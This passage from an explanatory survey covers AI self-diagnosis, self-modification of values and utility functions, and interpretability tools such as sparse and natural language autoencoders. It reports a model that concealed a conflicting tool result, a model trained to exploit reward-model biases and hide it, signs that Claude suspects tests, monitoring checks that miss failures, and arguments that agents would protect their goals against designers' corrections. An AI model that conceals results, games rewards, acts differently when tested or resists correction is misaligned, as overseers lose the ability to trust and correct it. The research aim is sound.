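*Self-Harness* (2026) comes closer to self-diagnosis. A model groups its own failures by type, proposes small changes to its harness, and keeps only those that pass tests on other tasks. Shah and Kathrotia report that different models starting from the same harness ended up with different changes, suited to their own bad habits. One model that explored for too long gained a mechanism to break repetitive loops, while a hastier one gained a second agent to review its work. Good self-diagnosis would produce this result,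 but so could selection, since each model keeps the edits that help it.

If two faults would leave identical logs, an agent cannot tell them apart by rereading the logs. *VERSE* (2026) proves that reanalysing existing evidence cannot reduce the error in choosing a repair below a certain floor. The agent has to run a new check whose result depends on which fault is present. For example, Qwen3-4B could have answered one counting question again with the suspect rule removed. A correct answer would have suggested that the rule was at fault, and another failure would have suggested a different cause.

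### Failures that nobody reports

All these agents were told about their failures, usually through a list of tasks with the wrong outcome. An agent working on its own has to notice its failures itself. The programs Cao and colleagues studied often missed failures that the agents could have repaired, largely because the programs checked the wrong things.

In Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers, one program checked that reaching a diver increased the number on board. The researchers then made the divers swim away. The submarine never reached another diver and rescues fell to zero, but the check reported no problem because it never ran. A crude alarm that went off when the program's success rate fell by half required no understanding of how the program worked, yet it missed only 7% of failures in this game, compared with 52% for the programs' own checks.

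The agents' instructions asked for checks on the assumptions behind each rule, but the improvement process kept whichever version played best and didn't reward checks for catching failures. Cao and colleagues then added a paragraph explaining that the agent would be called back only if a check failed. With this explanation, Codex, the strongest agent they tested this way, wrote checks that rescues were still happening, and the share of missed failures in new programs fell from 69% to 6%. The researchers had predicted that the problem would persist. It did for three open-weight models, which still missed 84% to 100% of failures in a report-writing task after reading the same explanation.

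Asking for more checks did not solve the problem. When Cao and colleagues told Codex to monitor every object and number in the game, its programs missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of episodes in which nothing had changed.

Cao and colleagues estimated how much the missed failures reduced performance by replaying ten-day runs of Seaquest in which the game changed before the fourth day. Without any repair, the programs achieved 35% of what they would have achieved in the unchanged game. They achieved 46% when their own checks triggered calls to the agent, and 81% when a separate monitor trained on normal runs triggered them. Replacing the agent with a perfect repairer but keeping the programs' own checks added only one percentage point.

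## Changing one's own values and judgement

The programs that played Seaquest could change their tactics but not the scoring rules. An agent that alters its own values or judgement is in a harder position, because it also alters the standard it will use to decide whether the change worked, so it may approve of a change for the worse.

### When the altered agent is the judge

A hypothetical AI assistant writes ten reports a day and spends much of its time checking doubtful facts, but one error a day still gets through. It gives itself 1 point per report and subtracts 3 per error, so it scores 7. It comes to see the checking as a flaw it calls fussiness. It predicts that without the fussiness it would write 14 reports a day and still let only one error through, for a score of 11.

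The assistant edits itself to remove the trait. It does then write 14 reports a day, but three errors get through, so by its original standard its score has fallen to 5. However, the edit has also made it care less about errors, so it now takes off only 1 point for each and calculates its score as 11, as it predicted.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per day | 10 | 14 |
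| Errors per day | 1 | 3 |
| Score by the original standard | 7 | 5 |
| Score by the altered standard | 9 | 11 |

The altered assistant could also approve of an edit in the opposite direction. Suppose the edit made it so careful that it wrote six reports a day with no errors, and also made it take off 6 points per error. By its new standard, it would score itself at 6 now and 4 before the edit, although by the original standard its score had fallen from 7 to 6. The altered assistant would approve of either edit, so its approval is no evidence that the edit was good.

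In the simple model, even a random edit helped an agent that could find out what the edit had really done and undo it. This assistant could restore its old version just as easily, but it wouldn't want to.

A record of the original scoring rule would expose the problem, and so would having an unaltered copy of the assistant judge the results. Tests would still help establish the facts, since the altered and unaltered assistants would agree that errors had tripled, though they would disagree about how much that mattered. The older standard is not always better. If a man has lost a prejudice, for example, his former self would be a poor judge of whether he had improved.

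In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically when an agent would accept a change to its own *utility function*, which scores what happens. Their agents can replace this function at any time. In one example, an agent earns rewards by playing chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it install a utility function that always returns 1, the top score. If the agent values each step at 0.9 times the one before, its scores under the new function add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10, a total it cannot exceed by playing chess well.

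Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent applies whatever utility function it will have at the time, so it installs the one that always returns 1. A "realistic" agent applies its present function and takes into account that the edited agent will make the later choices. It foresees that the edited agent would stop trying to win, so it leaves its utility function alone. An "ignorant" agent also applies its present function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now whatever it edits, so it sees no difference between editing and not editing and may damage itself by accident. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is realistic because, as *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes, it can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful by the present one.

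The assistant in the example chose the edit by its present standard, but it wrongly predicted one error a day instead of three. Everitt and colleagues assume that their agents know which modifications their actions will make, so the proof that realistic agents are safe does not cover an agent that misjudges how it will change.

### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

For some changes, people may be unable to make the necessary prediction at all. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul makes this argument about having a first child:

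1. To choose rationally, a person must be able to estimate, at least roughly, how good each outcome would be.
2. People usually decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what having a child is like before having one.
4. So they cannot estimate how good that outcome would be for them.
5. So a choice made on this basis is not rational, whether or not they choose to have a child.

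The third step draws on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that Mary could not have known beforehand whether she would find red joyful or frightening. Having a child can also change a person's core preferences. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches someone something they could not have learned otherwise and also changes what they care about.

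The second step limits the argument to choices that depend on what the new life would be like. Paul accepts that someone could rationally have a child for another reason, such as needing an heir. People often have reasons of that kind for changing their values. A woman who wants to become more honest may care about telling the truth even if it makes her life less pleasant.

Several philosophers think people know more than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that parenthood might then not be transformative for that person. This reply protects Paul's argument but means it applies to fewer people. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that partial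 knowledge is often enough to estimate how desirable an experience would be.

They also imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. It seems reasonable to look inside based on the testimony of people who already have. Paul replies that such a choice is no longer based on what the experience is like, and that people should make major personal decisions by their own values.

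Testimony has a further weakness when the experience changes people's values. Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) describes someone deciding whether to become a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, but the bite may have changed what they want, so their approval has the same problem as the altered assistant's. New parents can still usefully report how little they sleep, but they are less reliable guides to whether someone with different priorities would find the loss of sleep worthwhile.

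Someone could also ignore their own expectations and rely on statistics. Paul cites an analysis of surveys in which no group of parents reported greater emotional well-being than people without children, though the results of other studies differ. If Sally has always expected children to make her happy, Paul thinks it would be bizarre for her to remain childless just because of such averages. But Sally could combine the averages with her own expectations, giving less weight to whichever is less reliable, as an agent in the simple model combines introspection with a test.

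Even a perfect forecast would not settle whose preferences should count. Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of the values a person holds at different times. In the assistant's case, the edit loses 2 points by the original standard and gains 2 by the altered one. Equal weights would therefore produce a tie, and with unequal weights, whichever standard had more weight would decide the result. Paul objects that this method treats one's future self as another person. The method also assumes that a point on one scale is worth the same as a point on the other.

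Paul's own solution is to ask whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like and who one would become. This makes the choice rational for someone who values discovery, but it does not help them choose between two transformative options. For example, the assistant could justify becoming either more careful or less careful this way. Having a child mainly out of curiosity also seems to neglect the child's interests.

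Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggests making such decisions in small, reversible steps, such as living together before marrying. Small steps limit the damage from any one bad prediction, but the standard for judging each change may shift slightly along the way. If the assistant took off slightly fewer points for errors every week, each version might approve of the next until the assistant took off almost none. Comparing each new version with the first, rather than the previous one, would reveal the drift.

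### Agents that can change anything

Paul's argument applies only to new kinds of experience. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, David Roden makes a broader argument about agents he calls *hyperplastic*. A hyperplastic agent can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of itself without losing its agency or its ability to make further changes. A person who associates the taste of milk with unpleasant memories might need hours of therapy to break the connection, whereas a hyperplastic agent would find the relevant pathways in its brain or equivalent and disconnect them.

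Roden argues that such an agent could not plan its edits in terms of beliefs and desires. He starts from *anomalous monism*, a theory that Donald Davidson set out in 1970 in *Mental Events*. Davidson wanted to reconcile three claims that seem to conflict:

- Mental events and physical events cause one another.
- Causes and effects fall under strict laws, which have no exceptions.
- There are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events.

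Davidson's solution is that every mental event is also a physical event, and that strict laws apply to it only when it is described in physical terms. For example, Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that Justin has been murdered. A strict law may connect these events when they are described physically, but not when they are described as seeing blood and believing that someone was murdered.

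Davidson denies that there are strict laws of this second kind because people attribute beliefs by trying to make sense of a person as a whole, and they may revise one attribution in light of others. If Helen calmly goes on to make breakfast, an observer may decide that she never believed Justin was dead. A physical description of her brain does not depend on whether her behaviour makes sense, so no exact rule can match such descriptions to beliefs.

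Roden concludes that an agent could not reliably infer from a physical edit what it would believe or want afterwards. Rough rules based on past edits might work for a creature whose design stays much the same, but a hyperplastic agent's design keeps changing. It could not even assume that it would keep a belief until it found contrary evidence, because an edit might delete the belief. Such an agent would need some other vocabulary for planning, and people could not interpret it.

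The weakest step is from strict laws to reliable inference. In *Are There Psychophysical Laws?*, Colin McGinn distinguishes strict laws from looser generalisations that hold only with some probability or when other things are equal. Anaesthetists rely on such generalisations whenever they choose a dose. An agent could therefore accept Davidson's claim and still predict that an edit would probably make it calmer. In the simple model, planning could be worthwhile even if the agent's estimates were far less reliable than a strict law would make them. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) relies on a stronger assumption, that nobody can infer mental states from physical facts. That would support his conclusion, but it goes well beyond Davidson's claim.

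Roden argues more convincingly that rough rules fail for an agent that keeps changing, though how soon they fail depends on how much it changes. An agent that made one small edit at a time could check its rules after each edit. Hunter and colleagues used results from other models to help forecast the effects of fine-tuning, and researchers have also measured links between character traits and directions in a model's activations. These regularities might not hold after a radical redesign.

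An agent that can copy itself can also edit the copy, allow no further changes for a while, and watch what it does. The agent doesn't need a law connecting the edit to its effects, but this test won't show what the copy would do once it began to edit itself.

Roden accepts that hyperplasticity is an ideal limit and may not be possible in worlds like ours. His argument is therefore a warning about extreme self-change and does not show that ordinary self-changing agents cannot plan.

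### Reasons to stay predictable

An agent able to change everything about itself might decide not to. Roden got the idea of hyperplastic agents from Steve Omohundro, who expects self-improving systems to behave very differently. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argues that a better algorithm would benefit such a system for the rest of its existence, but that even a subtle change to its goals could make it act against its present goals for just as long. He thinks the system would therefore study itself closely before making any edits, protect its goals from change, and state them explicitly so that later versions could serve them. For example, an agent that loved books would not want an arsonist to give it the goal of burning them.

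Omohundro expects these systems to express their goals as a utility function, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would keep travelling in circles.

Explicit goals would avoid part of Roden's problem. If a chess program's goal is a line of code, the program can copy that line into its next version without working out how its physical states relate to its desires. But the line affects behaviour only through the rest of the program. If an edit changed how the program recognises a win, the same line would lead it to pursue something else. Current language models usually have no such line to copy, because their tendencies depend on the same weights as their other abilities.

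Omohundro allows a few exceptions. For instance, a system might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, to deter others from attacking. He also expects a system to get around any ban on self-modification that hinders its goals. Restraint that serves those goals should be more stable, because the system has no reason to evade it.

However, a system that wants to understand itself may not succeed. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) states that a system needs a precise model of its current design before it can redesign itself completely. Today's language models are far from having one. The results of Everitt and colleagues support Omohundro's expectation only for agents that foresee the effects of their edits and judge them by their present goals. An agent that misunderstood itself could damage its goals while trying to protect them.

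Protecting goals also has a drawback, because the goals may be wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. If its designers meant it to learn its values gradually, it might have reason to stop learning. Similarly, a fifteen-year-old who could make their values permanent would be unwise to do so.

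A more limited restraint is to keep only some parts fixed. Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that whatever part of a system makes a change must stay unmodified while it does so, and notes that systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine keep their benchmarks fixed while they change other things. An agent could likewise keep its standards fixed while it edited its skills, and consider changes to its standards separately. Roden could object that a hyperplastic agent can always remove its own restraints, but people can break their resolutions too, and others still predict their behaviour fairly well.

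### Reading beliefs and desires from the inside

Planning would be easier if a tool could work out from an agent's internals what it believes and wants. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes this as a research programme in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Such beliefs and wants are *propositional attitudes*, which are attitudes towards a statement, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Chalmers argues that detecting which concepts are active in a system is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. It also matters whether the system treats a statement as a goal or as a fact.

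Chalmers's long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. A chess program's log might record that it wants to win and is 80% confident that a certain queen move will do it. Such a log would have shown the altered assistant that it now took off 1 point for an error instead of 3, but not which standard was better.

The proposal builds on a problem the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, which was to use all the physical facts about a man called Karl to work out what he believes, desires and means. Davidson's version allowed only evidence from behaviour. Researchers can know almost everything about an AI system's computations, which is not possible with a person's brain, but they still lack a complete theory of which computations amount to believing or wanting something. Chalmers thinks partial theories are probably possible but expects the work to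 take decades.

Researchers have already planned some edits in terms of beliefs. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who located the activations in the language model GPT-J that mattered most when it placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris. They then altered the relevant layer so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The altered model also told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which is consistent with its having acquired a new belief. But when researchers gave a model edited this way the start of a sentence about a tower in Rome, it did not supply the name "Eiffel Tower". Describing the edit as a change of belief predicted some of its effects but not others, as one would expect of a rough generalisation.

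A model's goals are harder to detect from its activations than its beliefs, although goals matter more when changing its values. To train a probe for a model's beliefs about a board game, researchers can compare its activations with the actual board. They have no similar record of its goals.

There may also be no single correct description of an agent's beliefs and desires. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) argues that several incompatible sets may fit an agent equally well, especially if its beliefs and desires are whichever ones make the best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. The contents of a thought log would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

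An assistant planning to change itself might not know whether it checks its facts because it cares about accuracy or because it wants to avoid blame. These two descriptions predict different behaviour when nobody can trace an error back to the assistant, so an experiment on a copy could help decide between them. If two descriptions made the same predictions about every situation and every edit, the assistant could use either to plan. But it would still have trouble telling whether an edit had preserved its values, because one description might imply that it had and the other that it had not.

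## Reading a model's internals with external tools

Interpretability tools might make up for an agent's errors about itself. Some list the concepts active in a network, some trace how the network reached an answer, and some describe an activation in plain English. An agent could base a diagnosis on their output only if that output is true, and researchers have found this difficult to check.

### Splitting activations into features

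A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes thousands of numbers for each token at every layer. A single number rarely represents just one thing. In an early image-recognition network, for example, one unit responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the usual explanation is that a network with too few units stores unrelated concepts in the same ones.

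A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. It learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of patterns:

*activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …*

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, or feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards rebuilding the activation accurately but allows only a few *f* values to be above zero at once. One set of sparse autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features at each layer, 32 times as many as the activation has numbers. Because there are so many features and only a few are used at a time, each should ideally stand for one recognisable thing.

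The features come without names, so a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most and writes a label. To check a label, researchers have another model use it to predict how strongly the feature will activate on each token. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested published labels for Llama's features this way, and the predictions correlated with the real activations at only 0.43. The low correlation may be partly due to the predicting model, but Li and colleagues also found errors in the labels.

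Sparse autoencoders also miss part of a model's activations. Researchers can measure the loss by replacing the original activations with the rebuilt ones and running the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is rough and two years old. But an agent could study every feature and still not find a fault that lies in the part of the activations the features miss.

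### Tracing a computation

A list of active features does not show which of them affected the answer. Researchers can estimate this for a particular output with an *attribution graph*, the tool they used to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. They use gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would change another, to estimate how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output. The graph shows features as points and influences as arrows. Researchers can test an arrow by altering the feature at its start and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

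*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses an attribution graph to investigate a false report by Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different result.

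The graph showed features for "ends in 91" already active while Claude was reading the problem, so it had worked out the answer before using the tool. Its reply drew on both its own answer and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. The conversation alone could not have shown whether Claude had overlooked the tool's result or overridden it, and those faults might need different repairs.

Attribution graphs use features like those of sparse autoencoders, so they can miss the same things. Each graph covers only one output, and a trained researcher has to interpret it. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes this approach as giving up some rigour to work on the largest models.

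### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Anthropic released a tool whose output anyone can read. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two altered copies of the model under study. One copy, the describer, turns an activation into text, and the other, the rebuilder, turns the text back into an activation. Training works as follows:

1. The original model, which stays unchanged, reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one token and one layer.
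2. The describer receives the activation in place of a word in its instructions and writes a few short passages about it.
3. The rebuilder reads only those passages and produces an activation.
4. The researchers measure how far the rebuilt activation is from the original.
5. Training adjusts the rebuilder to reduce this error and rewards the describer for text that leads to a small one.

Neither copy works at first, because the describer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text excerpts and guess what a language model would be thinking at the end of each, then trained both copies on these guesses before starting the steps above. In some early runs without this training, the describer's text became garbled even as the rebuilding improved.

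Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score an NLA by the share of the variation in activations that it recovers:

*share recovered = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)*

A tool that always produced the average activation would score 0, and one that rebuilt every activation perfectly would score 1. The NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparation and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

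The researchers tested separately whether the descriptions were true, because the rebuilding score does not measure this. They chose activations that should contain a known fact, such as a user's occupation, and checked whether the description revealed it. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested, though sometimes only slightly. For example, Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on one test.

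The researchers also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Rewording the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made the rebuilding only slightly worse, so the rebuilder seems to have relied mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

Other tests changed what the model did. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its activation mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured some, but not all, of what affected the model's choice of rhyme.

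An NLA also helped researchers find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions showed that the model represented the user as really being a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

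### When the descriptions are false

Many statements in the descriptions are wrong. After Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. In a test on ordinary text, about 64% of statements about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28% of those naming a person or other specific entity and 24% of those giving finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these errors confabulation, although the false statements are about a text, not the causes of behaviour.

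The themes in these descriptions are more reliable than the details, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Deleting a true statement also tends to harm the rebuilding more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too inconsistent to settle individual cases. All these checks use statements about the text, which a reader can verify. Nobody can check a statement about what the model was planning or suspecting against the text, so it is unclear how often those statements are true.

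Other researchers tested how much the finished descriptions depend on Claude's initial guesses. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and varied only the guesses. In one version, every guess ended with a demand that Carthage be destroyed. The demand disappeared from the descriptions early in training, presumably because it took up space without helping the rebuilder.

In another version, they asked Claude to make false statements about each text and used an ordinary NLA for comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged which statements in the descriptions were plausible, meaning true of the text.

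| Initial guesses | Share of variation recovered: after preparation | Share recovered: after full training | Plausible statements: after preparation | Plausible statements: after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Although 99.3% of its statements were implausible, the NLA that began with false guesses rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary one. Full training made the ordinary NLA better at rebuilding activations but made its statements less plausible.

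Part of the explanation may be that a few true words carry most of the useful information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to invent everything else, and an NLA trained only on the passage about the end of the text recovered 0.67 of the variation. The false statements may also have been informative, because if Claude tends to invent the same kind of falsehood about the same kind of text, a rebuilder can learn to work backwards from it.

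The second possibility points to a general weakness of the method. Write *D* for the describer and *R* for the rebuilder, so that:

*rebuilt activation = R(D(activation))*

Suppose a new describer uses a codebook to replace each of *D*'s descriptions with a different one, writing "a recipe for soup" where *D* would have written "a history of Korea". A new rebuilder reverses the code and then does what *R* did. The rebuilt activations are the same, so the new pair gets the same score even if every description is false. The score shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that the text means what an English reader would take it to mean. Any pressure towards truth has to come from something other than the score, such as the initial guesses and a penalty Anthropic applies when the describer's writing drifts too far.

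An NLA can also score well while missing something important. The J-space, which holds the concepts Claude is disposed to report, accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations, so an NLA could miss the J-space entirely and still recover 70% of the variation.

NLAs can still be useful despite these results. The Qwen experiments used a small model and limited training data, and Opus 4.6's descriptions were much more accurate despite a lower rebuilding score of about 0.61. But the main evidence for believing a description comes from tests such as the rhyme edit and the search for faulty training data, and a high rebuilding score adds little to that evidence.

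### Finding a hidden motive

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) may reveal a thought that the model does not write down. In one safety test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer. It declined without saying that it suspected a test, but the NLA's description of one of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude thought it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a common coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

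Nobody can directly observe what Claude believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect the belief. When they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, signs of suspicion generally became rarer or stayed about as rare as before. In the blackmail test, the tool detected suspicion less often than Claude expressed it in its written reasoning. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but the tool found no sign of suspicion even in the tokens next to an openly stated one.

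The same study tested a task closer to self-diagnosis, which was to find the single cause of many odd habits. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictional Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because one of the listed biases was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

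An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the altered model and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew about these biases and was exploiting them. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders gave it features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive behind them. An agent relying on such features might remove the chocolate habit and leave the motive intact.

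The NLA helped the investigator connect the habits, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits the investigator found. NLAs trained on a later layer were less useful because they mentioned particular habits but not the motive. Even with the best layer, the investigator failed in most attempts.

### Copies and shared blind spots

An NLA is not fully independent of the model it reads, because its describer starts as a copy of that model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that such tools usually work better when they start from the model they read than from a different one, apparently because the model already contains much of what is needed to interpret its own activations.

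The investigation of Haiku shows how using a copy of the model can help. Some descriptions named the fictional Oxford study, although the texts used to train the NLA did not mention it. The describer must have got this information from the weights it inherited from the altered Haiku. The tool therefore drew on the model's self-knowledge as well as measuring the model from outside.

A copy trained to describe the original's activations might still report what the original would hide, because training rewards it for information that helps rebuild the activation, regardless of the impression that information gives. It also receives only one activation at a time, so it has less opportunity than the original to invent an explanation from the whole conversation. But if the original cannot put something into words, the copy may not be able to either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example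 of a model secretly trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. The model might be unable to name the trigger, although other tools could detect it.

Using several related models creates a similar problem. One Claude model wrote the initial guesses, others judged whether the descriptions were true, and another investigated the altered Haiku. If all of them shared a false assumption about how language models think, that assumption could go unnoticed at every stage.

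A simple probe avoids this because it contains no language model and no built-in assumptions about how models work. But a probe can be accurate without showing what information the model uses, and what it learns may not carry over to new material. When Rubin and colleagues tested their probes for random-weight networks on new sentences, the probes identified the altered sentence 21% to 29% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 11% or 12%, roughly chance, when the researchers removed the sentences' numbering.

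Someone or something must also interpret a tool's output and decide where to look next. The agent that investigated Haiku could sometimes search Haiku's training data too. It did better with only the early data, which contained the Oxford documents, than with all the data, when it concentrated on the later stages of training, apparently because it assumed that misbehaviour starts there. An agent studying itself could be misled by its own assumptions in the same way. Qwen3-4B overlooked a faulty counting rule, and a description of its activations would have been no easier for it to read.

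### Training models to report on themselves

Instead of consulting a separate tool, a model could learn to give better self-reports from what the tools have found. Li and colleagues tried this with three kinds of question about a model:

- What does this feature respond to?
- How would the answer change if we replaced one activation with the activation from a different text?
- How would the answer change if we removed a hint from the question?

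The researchers obtained the correct answers from feature labels and experiments on the model, then trained models to give these answers. To test whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer the last two questions about Qwen. The table shows how often each model's answers were entirely correct.

| Question about Qwen3-8B | Qwen, untrained | Llama, trained | Qwen, trained |
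|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing an activation | 5% | 54% | 64% |
| Effect of removing a hint | 9% | 58% | 83% |

The untrained Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it changed the answer about half the time. After training, it reported the hint's influence well. Training can therefore reduce the omission that would most mislead a diagnosis, at least for obvious hints added to multiple-choice questions.

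The trained Qwen's advantage over Llama looks like privileged access, but a closely related model may share such an advantage. When the models described features of Llama 3.1 8B, its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, with scores of 77 and 76 out of 100. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, which rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a component to convert the smaller model's activations into a form like its own. Similarity between the models' activations seems to matter more than whether they are the same model.

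The researchers kept the original model unchanged and trained a copy to explain it. Training altered the copy, so its answers described the model as it was before training and, strictly speaking, the copy was not reporting on itself. Blandfort and Pawar had the same difficulty.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, avoided this problem by measuring the model's state again at each step of training. Most of the experiments used models that contain many small networks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. Geiping asked, for instance, which expert a given layer had ranked highest for the word "cat". The answer does not appear in any text, but researchers can read it directly from the model's computation.

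The models learned to answer many such questions, including what they had considered the most likely alternative to the next word. They could not answer some others, such as how much weight the top expert had received compared with the rest. When training changed the correct answer, the models mostly gave the new one. When a tiny rounding difference decided between two nearly tied experts, a model usually named one of the two but could only guess which had been selected.

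Zilu Tang and colleagues, cited by Rubin and colleagues, found that a model can report an internal signal correctly by relying on other information that tends to accompany it. Such a report could fail after a self-change that separated the signal from that information. Tang and colleagues reduced this dependence by training on examples in which they had altered the signals directly. Rubin and colleagues also cite *introspection fine-tuning*, a method published in 2026 that trained small models to locate changes to their activations. Geiping objects that this kind of training covers only disturbances that researchers introduce, not a model's normal states.

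All these methods need correct answers to train on. Researchers can supply them for the effect of a hint or the choice of an expert, but not for why a model is too deferential or which of its motives led to a lie. An agent can also check for a hint's influence by removing the hint, so a trained self-report would mainly save time when there were many details to check. Li and colleagues recommend confirming such reports with more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

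### Interpretability at the end of 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it had largely moved away from its original aim of fully understanding how models work. The team now favours research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved hard, while translating activations into text has been easier. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitoring models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

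Lindsey also argues that such tools are becoming more necessary. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that relied on its written reasoning to review its own mistakes would have the same difficulty.

Google DeepMind's team described a similar move towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Existing tools are also still improving. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a version of the method behind the J-space that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

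Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, is more optimistic about understanding whole networks. Almost none of the units in the last layer of the early image network made sense to researchers, but in a version with a better design, 99% to 100% of them do. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that most units in today's largest language models are also understandable, and that networks never mixed unrelated concepts as much as researchers thought. If this is correct, an agent could study its own units directly, without a sparse autoencoder that might leave something out. It would still have to work out which of a vast number of units caused a particular fault.

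## Using knowledge of internals to choose a change

Experiments on language models have often found that the part of a network that produces a fault is not the best part to change. An agent that uses a tool to identify this part correctly might therefore still be wrong to assume that it should be the one changed. A description of how a network works now does not necessarily include what would happen if someone altered it.

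### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

When Kevin Meng and colleagues made GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they chose which layer to alter by *causal tracing*. In this method, a model first completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", giving "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Researchers then add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers:

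*tracing effect = probability of the right answer with activations restored − probability without*

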